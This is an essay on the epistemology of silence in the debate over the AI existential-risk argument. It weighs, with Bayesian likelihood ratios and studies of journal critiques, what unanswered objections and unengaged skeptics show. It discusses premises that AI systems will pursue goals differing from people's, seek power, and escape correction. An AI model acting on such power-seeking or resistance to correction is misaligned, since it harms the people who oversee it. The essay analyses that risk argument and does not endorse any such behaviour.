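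Even if Goldberg is right, this debate doesn't help proponents much. Posting an essay on a forum doesn't start a conversation with every AI researcher, and most of them have never given any sign of having read the essay. Its writer may seem to a busy researcher like the stranger on the train.

Goldberg's view fits better when a critic has replied to the argument in detail, attacking premise 4 but saying nothing about premise 2. This critic has joined the conversation and has presumably read both premises. But someone with a strong objection to premise 4 doesn't need a second objection, and may leave out a weaker one to premise 2 to keep readers focused on the strong one. The critic's silence therefore doesn't show that they examined premise 2 and found it sound.

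Lackey also argues that people with more authority and security have a stronger duty to object, because others listen to them and they risk less. This suggests that their silence deserves more attention. A tenured machine learning professor who has studied the argument, thinks it is wrong and has a large audience can object fairly easily, while a graduate student hoping for a job with people who accept the argument has more to lose.

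### How rarely anyone writes a critique

It is also normal for a paper to draw no published critique. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined 15 leading journals in each of 22 fields and found that 207 of the 330 journals accepted letters, commentaries or online comments criticizing papers they had published. In a sample of 2,066 research articles that those journals published in 2018, only 39 (1.9%) had a critique linked to them on the journal's website by 2021.

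Clinical medicine had the highest rate, at 13%. Fifteen of the 22 fields, including computer science and mathematics, had no linked critiques in the sample. A second method, which counted how many published items were critiques, gave an overall rate of 5.6%. Both methods leave out the 123 journals that don't accept critiques. If nobody had formally criticized any paper in those journals, the first method's overall rate for all 330 journals would be about 1.2%.

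Journals' rules for letters explain some of this. Among journals that stated limits, the median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two weeks, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words within three. A critic who needed a year to work out what was wrong with a paper would usually be too late to send a letter.

The lack of a published critique is therefore almost no evidence that an ordinary paper is sound. Suppose half of all papers were flawed and every critique was correct and aimed at a flawed paper. Only 3.8% of the flawed papers would have received a critique. The likelihood ratio for having no critique would be 1.04, which would raise a 30% prior that a paper is sound to 31%.

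Even when critics write, they seldom change the authors' minds. Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 critiques of the 39 articles. The authors replied to 44 of them, and in 41 cases said their conclusions stood. Only two critiques led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues didn't judge whether the replies were justified, but a reader who waits for authors to admit a mistake will see very few refutations.

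These figures may understate how much criticism the AI risk argument has attracted. The study did not count objections that researchers raised in their own papers, on social media or on PubPeer, and none of the 22 fields was philosophy, where people often write whole papers in reply to one another. The argument is also much better known than a typical journal article. Even so, proponents have to point to the reviews, contests and papers that examined it, because they can't assume that experts routinely check whatever gets published.

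### Why skeptics don't engage

Skeptics have given several reasons for leaving the argument alone, and some of these reveal more about the argument than others.

Some skeptics ignore the argument because they think its conclusion is too unlikely or too distant to deserve their time. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. This was mostly a judgment about timing, and the five-premise argument contains no dates. David Krueger, an AI researcher who is worried about the risk, was more sympathetic to his colleagues than many proponents are. In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), he suggested that machine-learning researchers had ignored the argument and might have been right to. His list of sensible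 reasons for suspicion includes the argument's resemblance to science fiction and the poor track record of people who feared new technology.

A rebuttal also takes time, which Garfinkel gave as a reason for skeptical researchers' silence, along with outsiders' fear of sounding ignorant. An engineer who has spent ten years training neural networks may have a good objection to premise 3 (that AI systems' goals will differ from what people want) but keep it private for fear of having missed a 2008 essay that answers it.

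Others would rather work on different harms. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, published a joint statement. They pointed to exploited workers, companies' use of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They mainly disputed which harms deserve attention, so their statement doesn't address most of the five premises.

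Of these reasons, only the belief that the conclusion is unlikely has much to do with whether the argument is sound, and even that belief often comes from a summary or a comparison with past scares. The other reasons would keep people away from good and bad arguments alike, which brings the likelihood ratio for being ignored closer to 1. Suppose experts are too busy to read half of all arguments, regardless of quality, and treat the other half as in the first example. They then ignore 70% of sound arguments and 90% of flawed ones. The ratio is 0.78, so a 30% prior falls to 25% instead of 18%.

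### Pressure to keep quiet

Some people may stay silent because they would lose friends or jobs if they spoke up. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) that when people face pressure not to share evidence against a claim, everyone else should be less confident in the claim, unless they have a special reason to think they have seen a fair sample of the evidence.

He imagines three engineers who are responsible for a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know that its materials are right and its structure is well designed. Each also knows a different reason to fear that it will break. One knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. Each engineer sees two reasons for confidence and one for worry, and so concludes that the dam will hold. Together,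 they have three reasons for worry and only two for confidence, but they don't find this out because nobody wants to be the one to cast doubt on the project.

Critics of the AI risk argument could end up in the same position. Suppose the published literature makes each of the five premises look 90% likely, given the earlier ones, so that all five have a 59% chance of being true. A machine-learning engineer privately knows something that lowers the probability of premise 2 to 70%. An economist knows something that lowers premise 4 to 70%, and a security specialist knows something that lowers premise 5 to 70%. Each of them puts the whole argument at 46%, and may decide that a modest doubt isn't worth a quarrel with colleagues. If they had shared what they knew, all three would have put it at 28%.

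Pressure not to criticize the argument is most likely among people who work for organizations that exist to reduce the risk, alongside colleagues and funders who accept the argument. These people know the argument best, so if they haven't published a flaw in it, that would normally be good evidence that it has none. That evidence is weaker the more they stand to lose by objecting.

The same reasoning applies to skeptics. In a company that sells AI, or a department where talk of extinction is embarrassing, three engineers might each have seen one alarming result and said nothing. Outsiders would then hear too few reasons for worry, and shouldn't treat the silence as a sign that the engineers had examined and rejected the argument.

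It is hard to know which pressure is stronger. The reviews of Carlsmith's report offer a small hint. Both anonymous reviewers gave a lower probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith did, and the economist chose not to publish. They may have had ordinary reasons for staying anonymous or not publishing, and three people are too few to show a pattern. A better test would be to ask a large group of researchers for their views twice, once under their own names and once anonymously, and compare the answers.

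In the detection formula, pressure lowers the chance that someone who finds a flaw will publish it. If pressure cuts that chance from 60% to 30%, the detection probability falls from the earlier 17% to about 8%, and the lack of a refutation raises a 30% prior to 32% instead of 34%. On this calculation, pressure weakens the support that silence gives the argument but doesn't count against it.

Joshi's argument also casts doubt on the 30%. He gives the analogy of drawing ten marbles from the top of a jar of 100 and getting eight blue and two red. This would normally be good evidence that most of the marbles are blue, but it is much weaker if the red ones are heavier and sink when someone shakes the jar. People who arrived at 30% by reading what others were willing to publish may have relied on a similarly skewed sample.

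One objection is that social pressure also keeps nonsense from spreading. Joshi accepts this where genuine experts have already dealt with misleading evidence, such as a small study that seems to link a vaccine to autism. He also distinguishes penalizing people for sloppy statistics from penalizing them for an unpopular conclusion. But experts deserve this trust only if they are free of such pressure themselves, and some questions fall outside any one group's expertise. The AI risk argument draws on machine learning, economics and politics, so no single profession can tell everyone else that it is safe to ignore the argument or its critics.

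### Skeptics with a rival picture

Some skeptics write at length about AI's future without going through the argument's premises. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They say they set out to state a worldview, not defend a proposition, and that a point-by-point answer to the superintelligence literature would have made the essay several times longer.

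Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to reorganize production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will keep control through measures such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

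If they are right, premise 5 (that people will not be able to correct or stop the systems in time) is false. They do make some direct objections. For example, they argue that an AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This objection works against the old story of the paperclip maker, but less well against a system that understands what people want and has other goals.

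Mostly, though, they offer a rival account and leave readers to decide which is more plausible. This can lower a reader's confidence a good deal without refuting the argument. Someone who gives the first four premises 90% each and the fifth 80% should put the chance that all five are true at 52%. If the essay persuades this person to lower premise 5 to 50%, that chance falls to 33%.

Proponents can reply that electricity never had goals, and that factory owners had to install the motors themselves. The history of technologies that people had to adopt may be a poor guide to one that can write its own software. Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that AI will keep improving rapidly, and may even come to automate AI research, and still maintain that how fast it changes the world will depend largely on how fast people and organizations adapt. They would then disagree with proponents more about premise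 5 than about whether AI will keep getting more capable.

When skeptics offer a rival account of AI instead of staying silent, that account can be tested against events. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI systems come to do much better at either, their account should lose support, and anyone who relied on it to dismiss the AI risk argument should become less confident in that dismissal.

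## When proponents do not answer a critique

An unanswered critique of the AI risk argument differs from silence by skeptics because someone has reported a flaw. Readers must judge the critique without hearing from the proponents, who know the argument best. Proponents may have no good answer, but they may also think the critique is too weak to bother with, believe they answered it years ago, or not know it exists.

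### Must experts answer bad objections?

Most people can't assess scientific evidence, so they have to trust scientists. Some philosophers think this trust is reasonable only if people have some assurance that the scientists can answer objections. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) traces this idea from Mill to the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright, who developed it in 2021. Wright holds that nobody should censor any objections, even those of flat-earthers, because most people can't tell which ones are serious.

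By Levy's account, Hrishikesh Joshi, who imagined the three dam engineers, went further in 2025 and argued that outsiders have to see experts answer even poor objections. He thinks this applies to scientists too, because each is an expert on only a tiny part of a field and has to trust others about the rest. He concludes that if experts ignore poor objections, nearly everyone loses their grounds for believing most of what scientists have found.

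Counting every unanswered critique against proponents of the AI risk argument would be very hard on them, since it would include every critical blog post they ignored. Levy thinks it would also be useless, because people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't tell a good answer from a bluff either. Watching experts reply therefore wouldn't restore their trust.

Levy is mostly right about someone who reads only the objection and the reply. But readers can also watch what the critic does next. Critics usually understand the subject and don't like to concede. Suppose they concede after 20% of correct replies and 2% of mistaken ones. A reader who thought a reply had a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to 91% if the critic concedes, and lower it only to 45% if the critic doesn't. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from public exchanges, but mainly in the rare cases where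 someone concedes.

Levy offers another basis for trust, modeled on Goldberg's idea of coverage. A layperson can ignore an unanswered objection if they are justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, the experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change the experts' minds, it would have changed them.
3. If it had changed their minds, the layperson would have heard.

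Levy admits that the third condition often fails. Suppose a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss this by reasoning that they would have heard about it if it were true, because no newspaper would report such a small revision. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy thinks the condition holds for the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy.

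The conditions must also hold, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether they do. Levy accepts that someone who dismisses good objections to bad science may have exactly the same reasons, as far as either can tell, as someone who dismisses bad objections to good science.

The conditions don't have to hold perfectly to be useful. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding for a good objection, given the ones before it, and that bad objections never change experts' minds. A reader would then hear of experts changing their minds in response to about 51% of good objections. Someone who gave an objection a 30% chance of being good, and hadn't heard of any expert changing their mind, should lower that to 17%. If each condition has only a 50% chance of holding, they should lower it only to 27%.

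### Who the experts are

People broadly agree on who the experts on climate change are, but not on who the experts on AI risk are. They might be AI safety researchers, machine-learning researchers in general, or philosophers who study the argument. Philosophers also disagree about how much the public's opinion matters in deciding who is an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues against the view that people have authority as experts only if the public considers them reliable. If Watson is right, the public can't settle who the experts on AI risk are by preferring Hinton to LeCun.

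The first condition is more likely to hold for AI safety researchers than for most machine-learning researchers. AI safety researchers know the literature and want to defend it, so they are likely to notice a good objection, though they have sometimes been slow to answer one. Most machine-learning researchers have never examined the argument closely, so they would have no reason to answer even a good objection to it.

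The second condition looks doubtful for both proponents and skeptics. After reading Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares and David Thorstad disagreed so much about how hard it will be to build aligned systems that at least one of them must hold a badly mistaken view despite good objections to it.

As for the third, newspapers would certainly report it if most AI researchers concluded that the danger was imaginary. They would be much less likely to report that specialists had stopped inferring "AI systems will seek power" from "power is useful". Several specialists have stopped, and this has received little publicity. A layperson may therefore be entitled to think they would have heard if researchers had rejected the whole worry, but not if researchers had rejected only one of the five premises.

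### How often authors answer

The best figures on how authors respond to their critics come from medicine. *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters to the editor* (Gøtzsche et al., 2010) examined 350 research papers in the BMJ, a British medical journal whose readers can post comments online. Between October 2005 and September 2007, readers criticized 105 of the papers (30%) for problems that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. Authors replied in 47 of these cases (45%).

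That reply rate is low for BMJ, which now tells authors on its *Rapid responses* page that they have an academic duty to respond to substantive criticism. Schriger and Altman (2010), in *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, wrote that the result reinforced the findings of the few earlier studies. Someone who posts a critique of an AI risk argument on a blog has no editor to press for an answer, so silence there is unsurprising.

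Two editors rated the severity of each criticism. The average score was 2.2 both for criticisms that authors answered and for those they ignored, so in this sample a reader could learn nothing about a criticism's severity from the authors' silence. If authors ignore 55% of strong criticisms and 55% of weak ones, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

If proponents ignore strong and weak critiques equally often, the ratio is 1, and their silence is no reason to give a critique more or less weight. If reading it convinced someone that there was a 30% chance of a flaw in premise 3, the chance remains 30%. It is then a mistake to treat the critique as having no force until proponents acknowledge it, as proponents sometimes do, or to treat their silence as an admission that it is right, as skeptics sometimes do.

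Severity is also different from correctness, because a critique that would be devastating if true can still be false. Proponents may prefer to answer mistaken critiques, since those are the ones they can rebut. Suppose they answer 60% of mistaken critiques and 30% of correct ones. Silence is then 1.75 times as likely after a correct critique, so a reader who gave the critique a 30% chance of being correct should raise that to 43% if proponents don't answer. But if they answer 30% of mistaken critiques and 60% of correct ones, perhaps because they don't waste time on nonsense, the reader should lower the 30% to 20%. Readers therefore need to know how proponents choose which critiques to answer before they can tell whether silence makes a critique more or less likely to be correct.

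A reply doesn't settle much either. Gøtzsche and colleagues asked both editors and critics whether the authors had dealt with the criticism fully, partly or not at all. On a scale where higher scores meant worse replies, the editors gave an average of 1.4 and the critics 2.3. Neither group thought that authors replied better or worse when the criticism was more severe. The critics may have been too hard to please, in which case an outsider could wait a long time for one to concede, or the editors may have been too lenient, in which case a neutral judge's opinion is less reliable.

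*COMPare*, a study of how researchers responded to letters about 58 misreported clinical trials, supports Levy's worry about bluffing. The researchers replied at length, but often with inaccurate statements, personal attacks and distractions. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the initial letters, so the researchers criticized in those letters had no chance to answer in print, and it would be unfair to blame them for their silence.

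Whether authors answer a critique also depends on where it appears. Hardwicke and colleagues found that authors answered about three quarters of critiques, a much higher rate than in the BMJ study. Most of the critiques in the Hardwicke study were published letters, which authors were more likely to answer than comments on a website. Only two of the 44 replies included new data, and only four included new analyses.

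### Answering only the weak critics

A proponent who answers some critics but ignores others reveals more than one who answers none. Harris and colleagues developed their model of faint praise for a similar case, in which a mathematics teacher praises only a student's punctuality and appearance.

The model allows for three things a source might do about a claim *h*, such as "this student is good at mathematics". The source can affirm it, deny it or say nothing. Saying nothing counts against the claim whenever

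P(nothing | *h* is true) < P(nothing | *h* is false)

This holds for a teacher who knows the student and wants to help, but for the tutor who rarely met him, the two probabilities are about equal.

Harris and colleagues asked their participants to estimate these probabilities. Among the 62 who had read only the weak reference and given usable estimates, all but four thought the referee was more likely to say nothing about a poor mathematician than a good one. None of the four lowered their opinion of the student. Across all 62, the ratings people gave correlated at 0.43 with the ratings that Bayes' theorem predicted from their own estimates. A third group read that the student was clever and quick to learn before reading that he was punctual. For them, the remark about punctuality slightly raised his rating, because the referee had already covered what mattered.

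Suppose a proponent has spent a month rebutting weak critics and has clearly read the strongest critic, but hasn't replied. Suppose also that someone in this position would publish a good answer 70% of the time if they had one, and would publish some sort of answer 10% of the time if they didn't. Silence is then 30% likely if the proponent has a good answer and 90% likely if they don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third. A reader who thought there was a 60% chance that the proponent had a good answer should lower that to 33%.

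If the same proponent had answered nobody, the reader might suppose they were busy. Say a busy proponent publishes an answer 10% of the time if they have a good one and 3% of the time if they don't. The reader's probability that the proponent has a good answer then falls only from 60% to 58%. So the month of rebuttals can leave the reader more doubtful than before, even if every rebuttal was correct. A proponent who answered the strongest critic first could rebut the weak ones afterwards without raising this doubt.

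A proponent's silence is not evidence that a critique is right if the proponent has never read it. Silence is also weaker evidence if proponents choose which critics to answer by the size of the critics' audiences. A senator's bad objection in a national newspaper may need an answer more urgently than a philosopher's good one in a journal. A proponent may also have no answer to a critique that is wrong, because finding the mistake takes time.

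### Karnofsky and the tool that only gives advice

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biographical page, his critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections:

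- **Proofs of safety would fail.** Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an all-powerful AI had safe goals, he saw more than a 90% chance of disaster, because a small error would be enough and nobody could test the design first.
- **AI could be a tool.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. A very advanced AI could also calculate the best action, report it, and leave people to decide.
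- **The scenario is too specific.** It depends on a sudden jump to general AI, and he hadn't seen anyone argue publicly that such a jump was likely.

The objection about proofs applies to the institute's remedy, so it gives no reason to fear AI less. If anything, it supports premise 5, that people will not be able to correct or stop the systems in time. The tool objection threatens the AI risk argument most directly, because premise 2 requires systems that pursue goals, and a tool of this kind wouldn't.

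Karnofsky complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the difference between tools and agents. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and commented that he generally agreed that the complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's description of the replies to Karnofsky as mostly old answers with a different emphasis, because Muehlhauser didn't think anyone had set out any such answers clearly.

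Karnofsky had also checked the references people gave him. One was a recent paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which dealt with question-answering AI by citing another paper. That paper, as he read it, assumed that such a system would be an agent locked in a box. Another was Omohundro's 2008 article, which defined artificial intelligence as something that has goals. None of these references addressed the objection, though each appeared to at first.

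Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both replied fairly quickly, and by September 2012 Karnofsky had responded in the comments. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* addresses only the tool objection, and he admitted he hadn't had time to explore every possibility. Muehlhauser set out to go through Karnofsky's points one by one.

Yudkowsky argued that a tool would be harder to make safe than it sounds. A chess computer can recommend moving a pawn, but its recommendation rests on a search through billions of positions that no person could follow. Telling the tool to give advice that people will understand creates new problems. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. He also pointed out that programmers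 often prefer software that acts without asking. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve.

He also defended the earlier silence. Respected researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions to the problem of dangerous AI, and tool AI was not the one that occurred to Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, or the one in the leading textbook. The institute couldn't discuss all of them, so he thought its failure to discuss this one didn't show negligence. This is a good defense, because if the institute would probably have overlooked the idea whether it was right or wrong, its silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

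Yudkowsky's reply also answers much of the objection. It shows that tools have dangers of their own and that developers have reasons to build agents, but not that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. Early chatbots, which mostly answered questions, were rather like what Karnofsky had in mind. Companies have since turned them into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, as Yudkowsky's examples would lead one to expect.

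By contrast, in 2018 and 2020 Garfinkel was still making much the same objection about a sudden jump, so whatever proponents wrote about it in the meantime had not satisfied him.

Karnofsky kept talking to his opponents. Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records one discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records another. At the start of the second, they had been arguing for 20 months, but Yudkowsky remarked that if Karnofsky had ever gone on record at length about existential risk, he had missed it. Muehlhauser added that his own last guess about Karnofsky's views had apparently been wrong.

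Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, and left in 2024 to work on the risks that advanced AI poses to international security. This career change does not show that he withdrew his objections. He already considered existential risk a promising area for donors in 2012, and someone can take a danger seriously while rejecting a particular argument for it.

### Later critiques

Several later critiques have also drawn replies, though usually from people other than those the critic had in mind.

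| Critique | Replies include | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel on the classic arguments, 2018–2020 | Elverlin's videos | Partly accepted |
| Gallow on power-seeking, 2023 | Cappelen and colleagues; Tarsney's narrower version | Defenders accept part of it |
| Barnett and colleagues on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | S.K.'s essay | Unresolved |
| A skeptical blogger's review of the same book | Max Harms of MIRI | Unresolved |

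The table can't show how often proponents answer, because a critique that starts an argument is easier to find and remember than one that nobody mentions. Its examples also show that a reply would be easy to miss. Elverlin replied on video, Karnofsky responded to his critics in comment threads, and part of that debate took place in private conversations that somebody later transcribed.

Someone who looks for a reply and finds none should be slow to conclude that proponents never gave one. If there is a 70% chance that a reply exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time, then after an unsuccessful search there is still a 48% chance that it exists. Asking the proponent is much more reliable, as Karnofsky found when he showed Muehlhauser his draft.

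An answer may also be older than the critique. Grace wrote in 2022 that some of the gaps she saw in the basic argument might already have been filled in writings she hadn't read. One gap concerns Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, so that if designers left out a single value, such as our dislike of boredom, the future could be worthless. Grace answered that a picture of a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks wrong without a nose, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. An AI that learned values from examples might likewise make only small errors, and proponents need to show that small errors would be disastrous.

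A proponent could answer Grace's critique by writing a new essay or by citing an old one that discusses small errors in learned values. Citing the original essay on fragility wouldn't be enough, because that is the essay Grace was criticizing.

Grace's list is also useful when proponents don't reply, because readers can compare it with events themselves. For each gap, she described what the world might look like if the gap mattered. For example, if economic pressure doesn't produce strongly goal-directed AI, companies should have no trouble making systems without goals, and training should never produce an agent by surprise. If small errors in values are harmless, people who heard about a system's intentions shouldn't be able to guess whether it was an AI or a human.

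### When somebody else's reply is enough

If a critique concerns the argument itself, it doesn't matter who answers it, because whether a step in the argument is invalid or the critique is mistaken doesn't depend on who points it out. Yudkowsky doesn't have to answer every critic of premise 3 personally if S.K. or anybody else has answered them well.

But the reply has to defend the premise the proponent uses. Proponents who rely on Tarsney's narrower version of premise 4 have to give up the broader claim that almost any advanced system would seek power, and they can't cite Tarsney in defense of it.

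Several third-party replies can also be worse than one, because the critic may not know which of them the proponents accept. Karnofsky had heard three different answers to his tool objection before he published it. Some people told him that powerful AI would have to rewrite itself and would become an agent in the process, some that a tool would do dangerous things to collect data, and some that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He noted that the last answer has quite different implications from the institute's view, because someone reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would probably ignore any theory of how to make it friendly. He could have rebutted any of these answers without knowing whether he had rebutted the institute, so he wanted it to choose one and defend it.

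Readers can also easily overestimate how many critiques one reply covers. Like Barnett and colleagues, the prizewinner Pope objects to comparisons between AI training and human evolution, but Pope does so to dispute the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behavior. S.K.'s reply to Barnett and colleagues is relevant to what goals a trained system will have, but hardly to sudden leaps in ability.

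Some complaints are about particular people, and others may be unable to answer them. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear what they expected from AI systems weaker than superintelligence. A third party could settle this by finding an old prediction in their writings. Without one, only Yudkowsky and Soares can say what they expected. A defender could work out what the theory *should* have predicted, but that would not show what the two expected.

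### The same test for skeptics

Skeptics also leave points unanswered. Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which statements in a list about unfriendly AI he denied, and Caplan (2016) went through them in order, which is more than most skeptics have done. But the first item on the list contained several claims, including that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other statements too full of jargon to know whether he agreed, and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing.

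Moral internalism is, roughly, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. A person could reject that and still think that ordinary training will produce well-behaved AI. So Caplan replied to every part of Yudkowsky's item without really addressing most of it, and Yudkowsky was partly to blame for packing so much into it. Since Caplan openly said that he didn't follow the jargon, his failure to dispute those claims is no sign that he agreed or had no answer.

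A skeptic who knows the literature is more like the teacher. Suppose this skeptic writes ten essays ridiculing the scenario in which an AI takes an order too literally and turns the world into paperclips, but never discusses a system that understands its orders and has other goals. Readers then have the same reason for suspicion as they do with a proponent who answers only weak critics. With the figures used for the proponent, a reader who thought there was a 60% chance that the skeptic had a good answer should lower that estimate to 33%.

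Counting only one side's silences can badly skew a reader's estimate, even if each silence is weak evidence. Suppose proponents and skeptics have each left ten points unanswered, and each silence is independent evidence against the silent side with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A reader who starts by giving the AI risk argument a 50% chance of being sound will end at 14% if they count only the proponents' silences, 86% if they count only the skeptics', and 50% if they count both.
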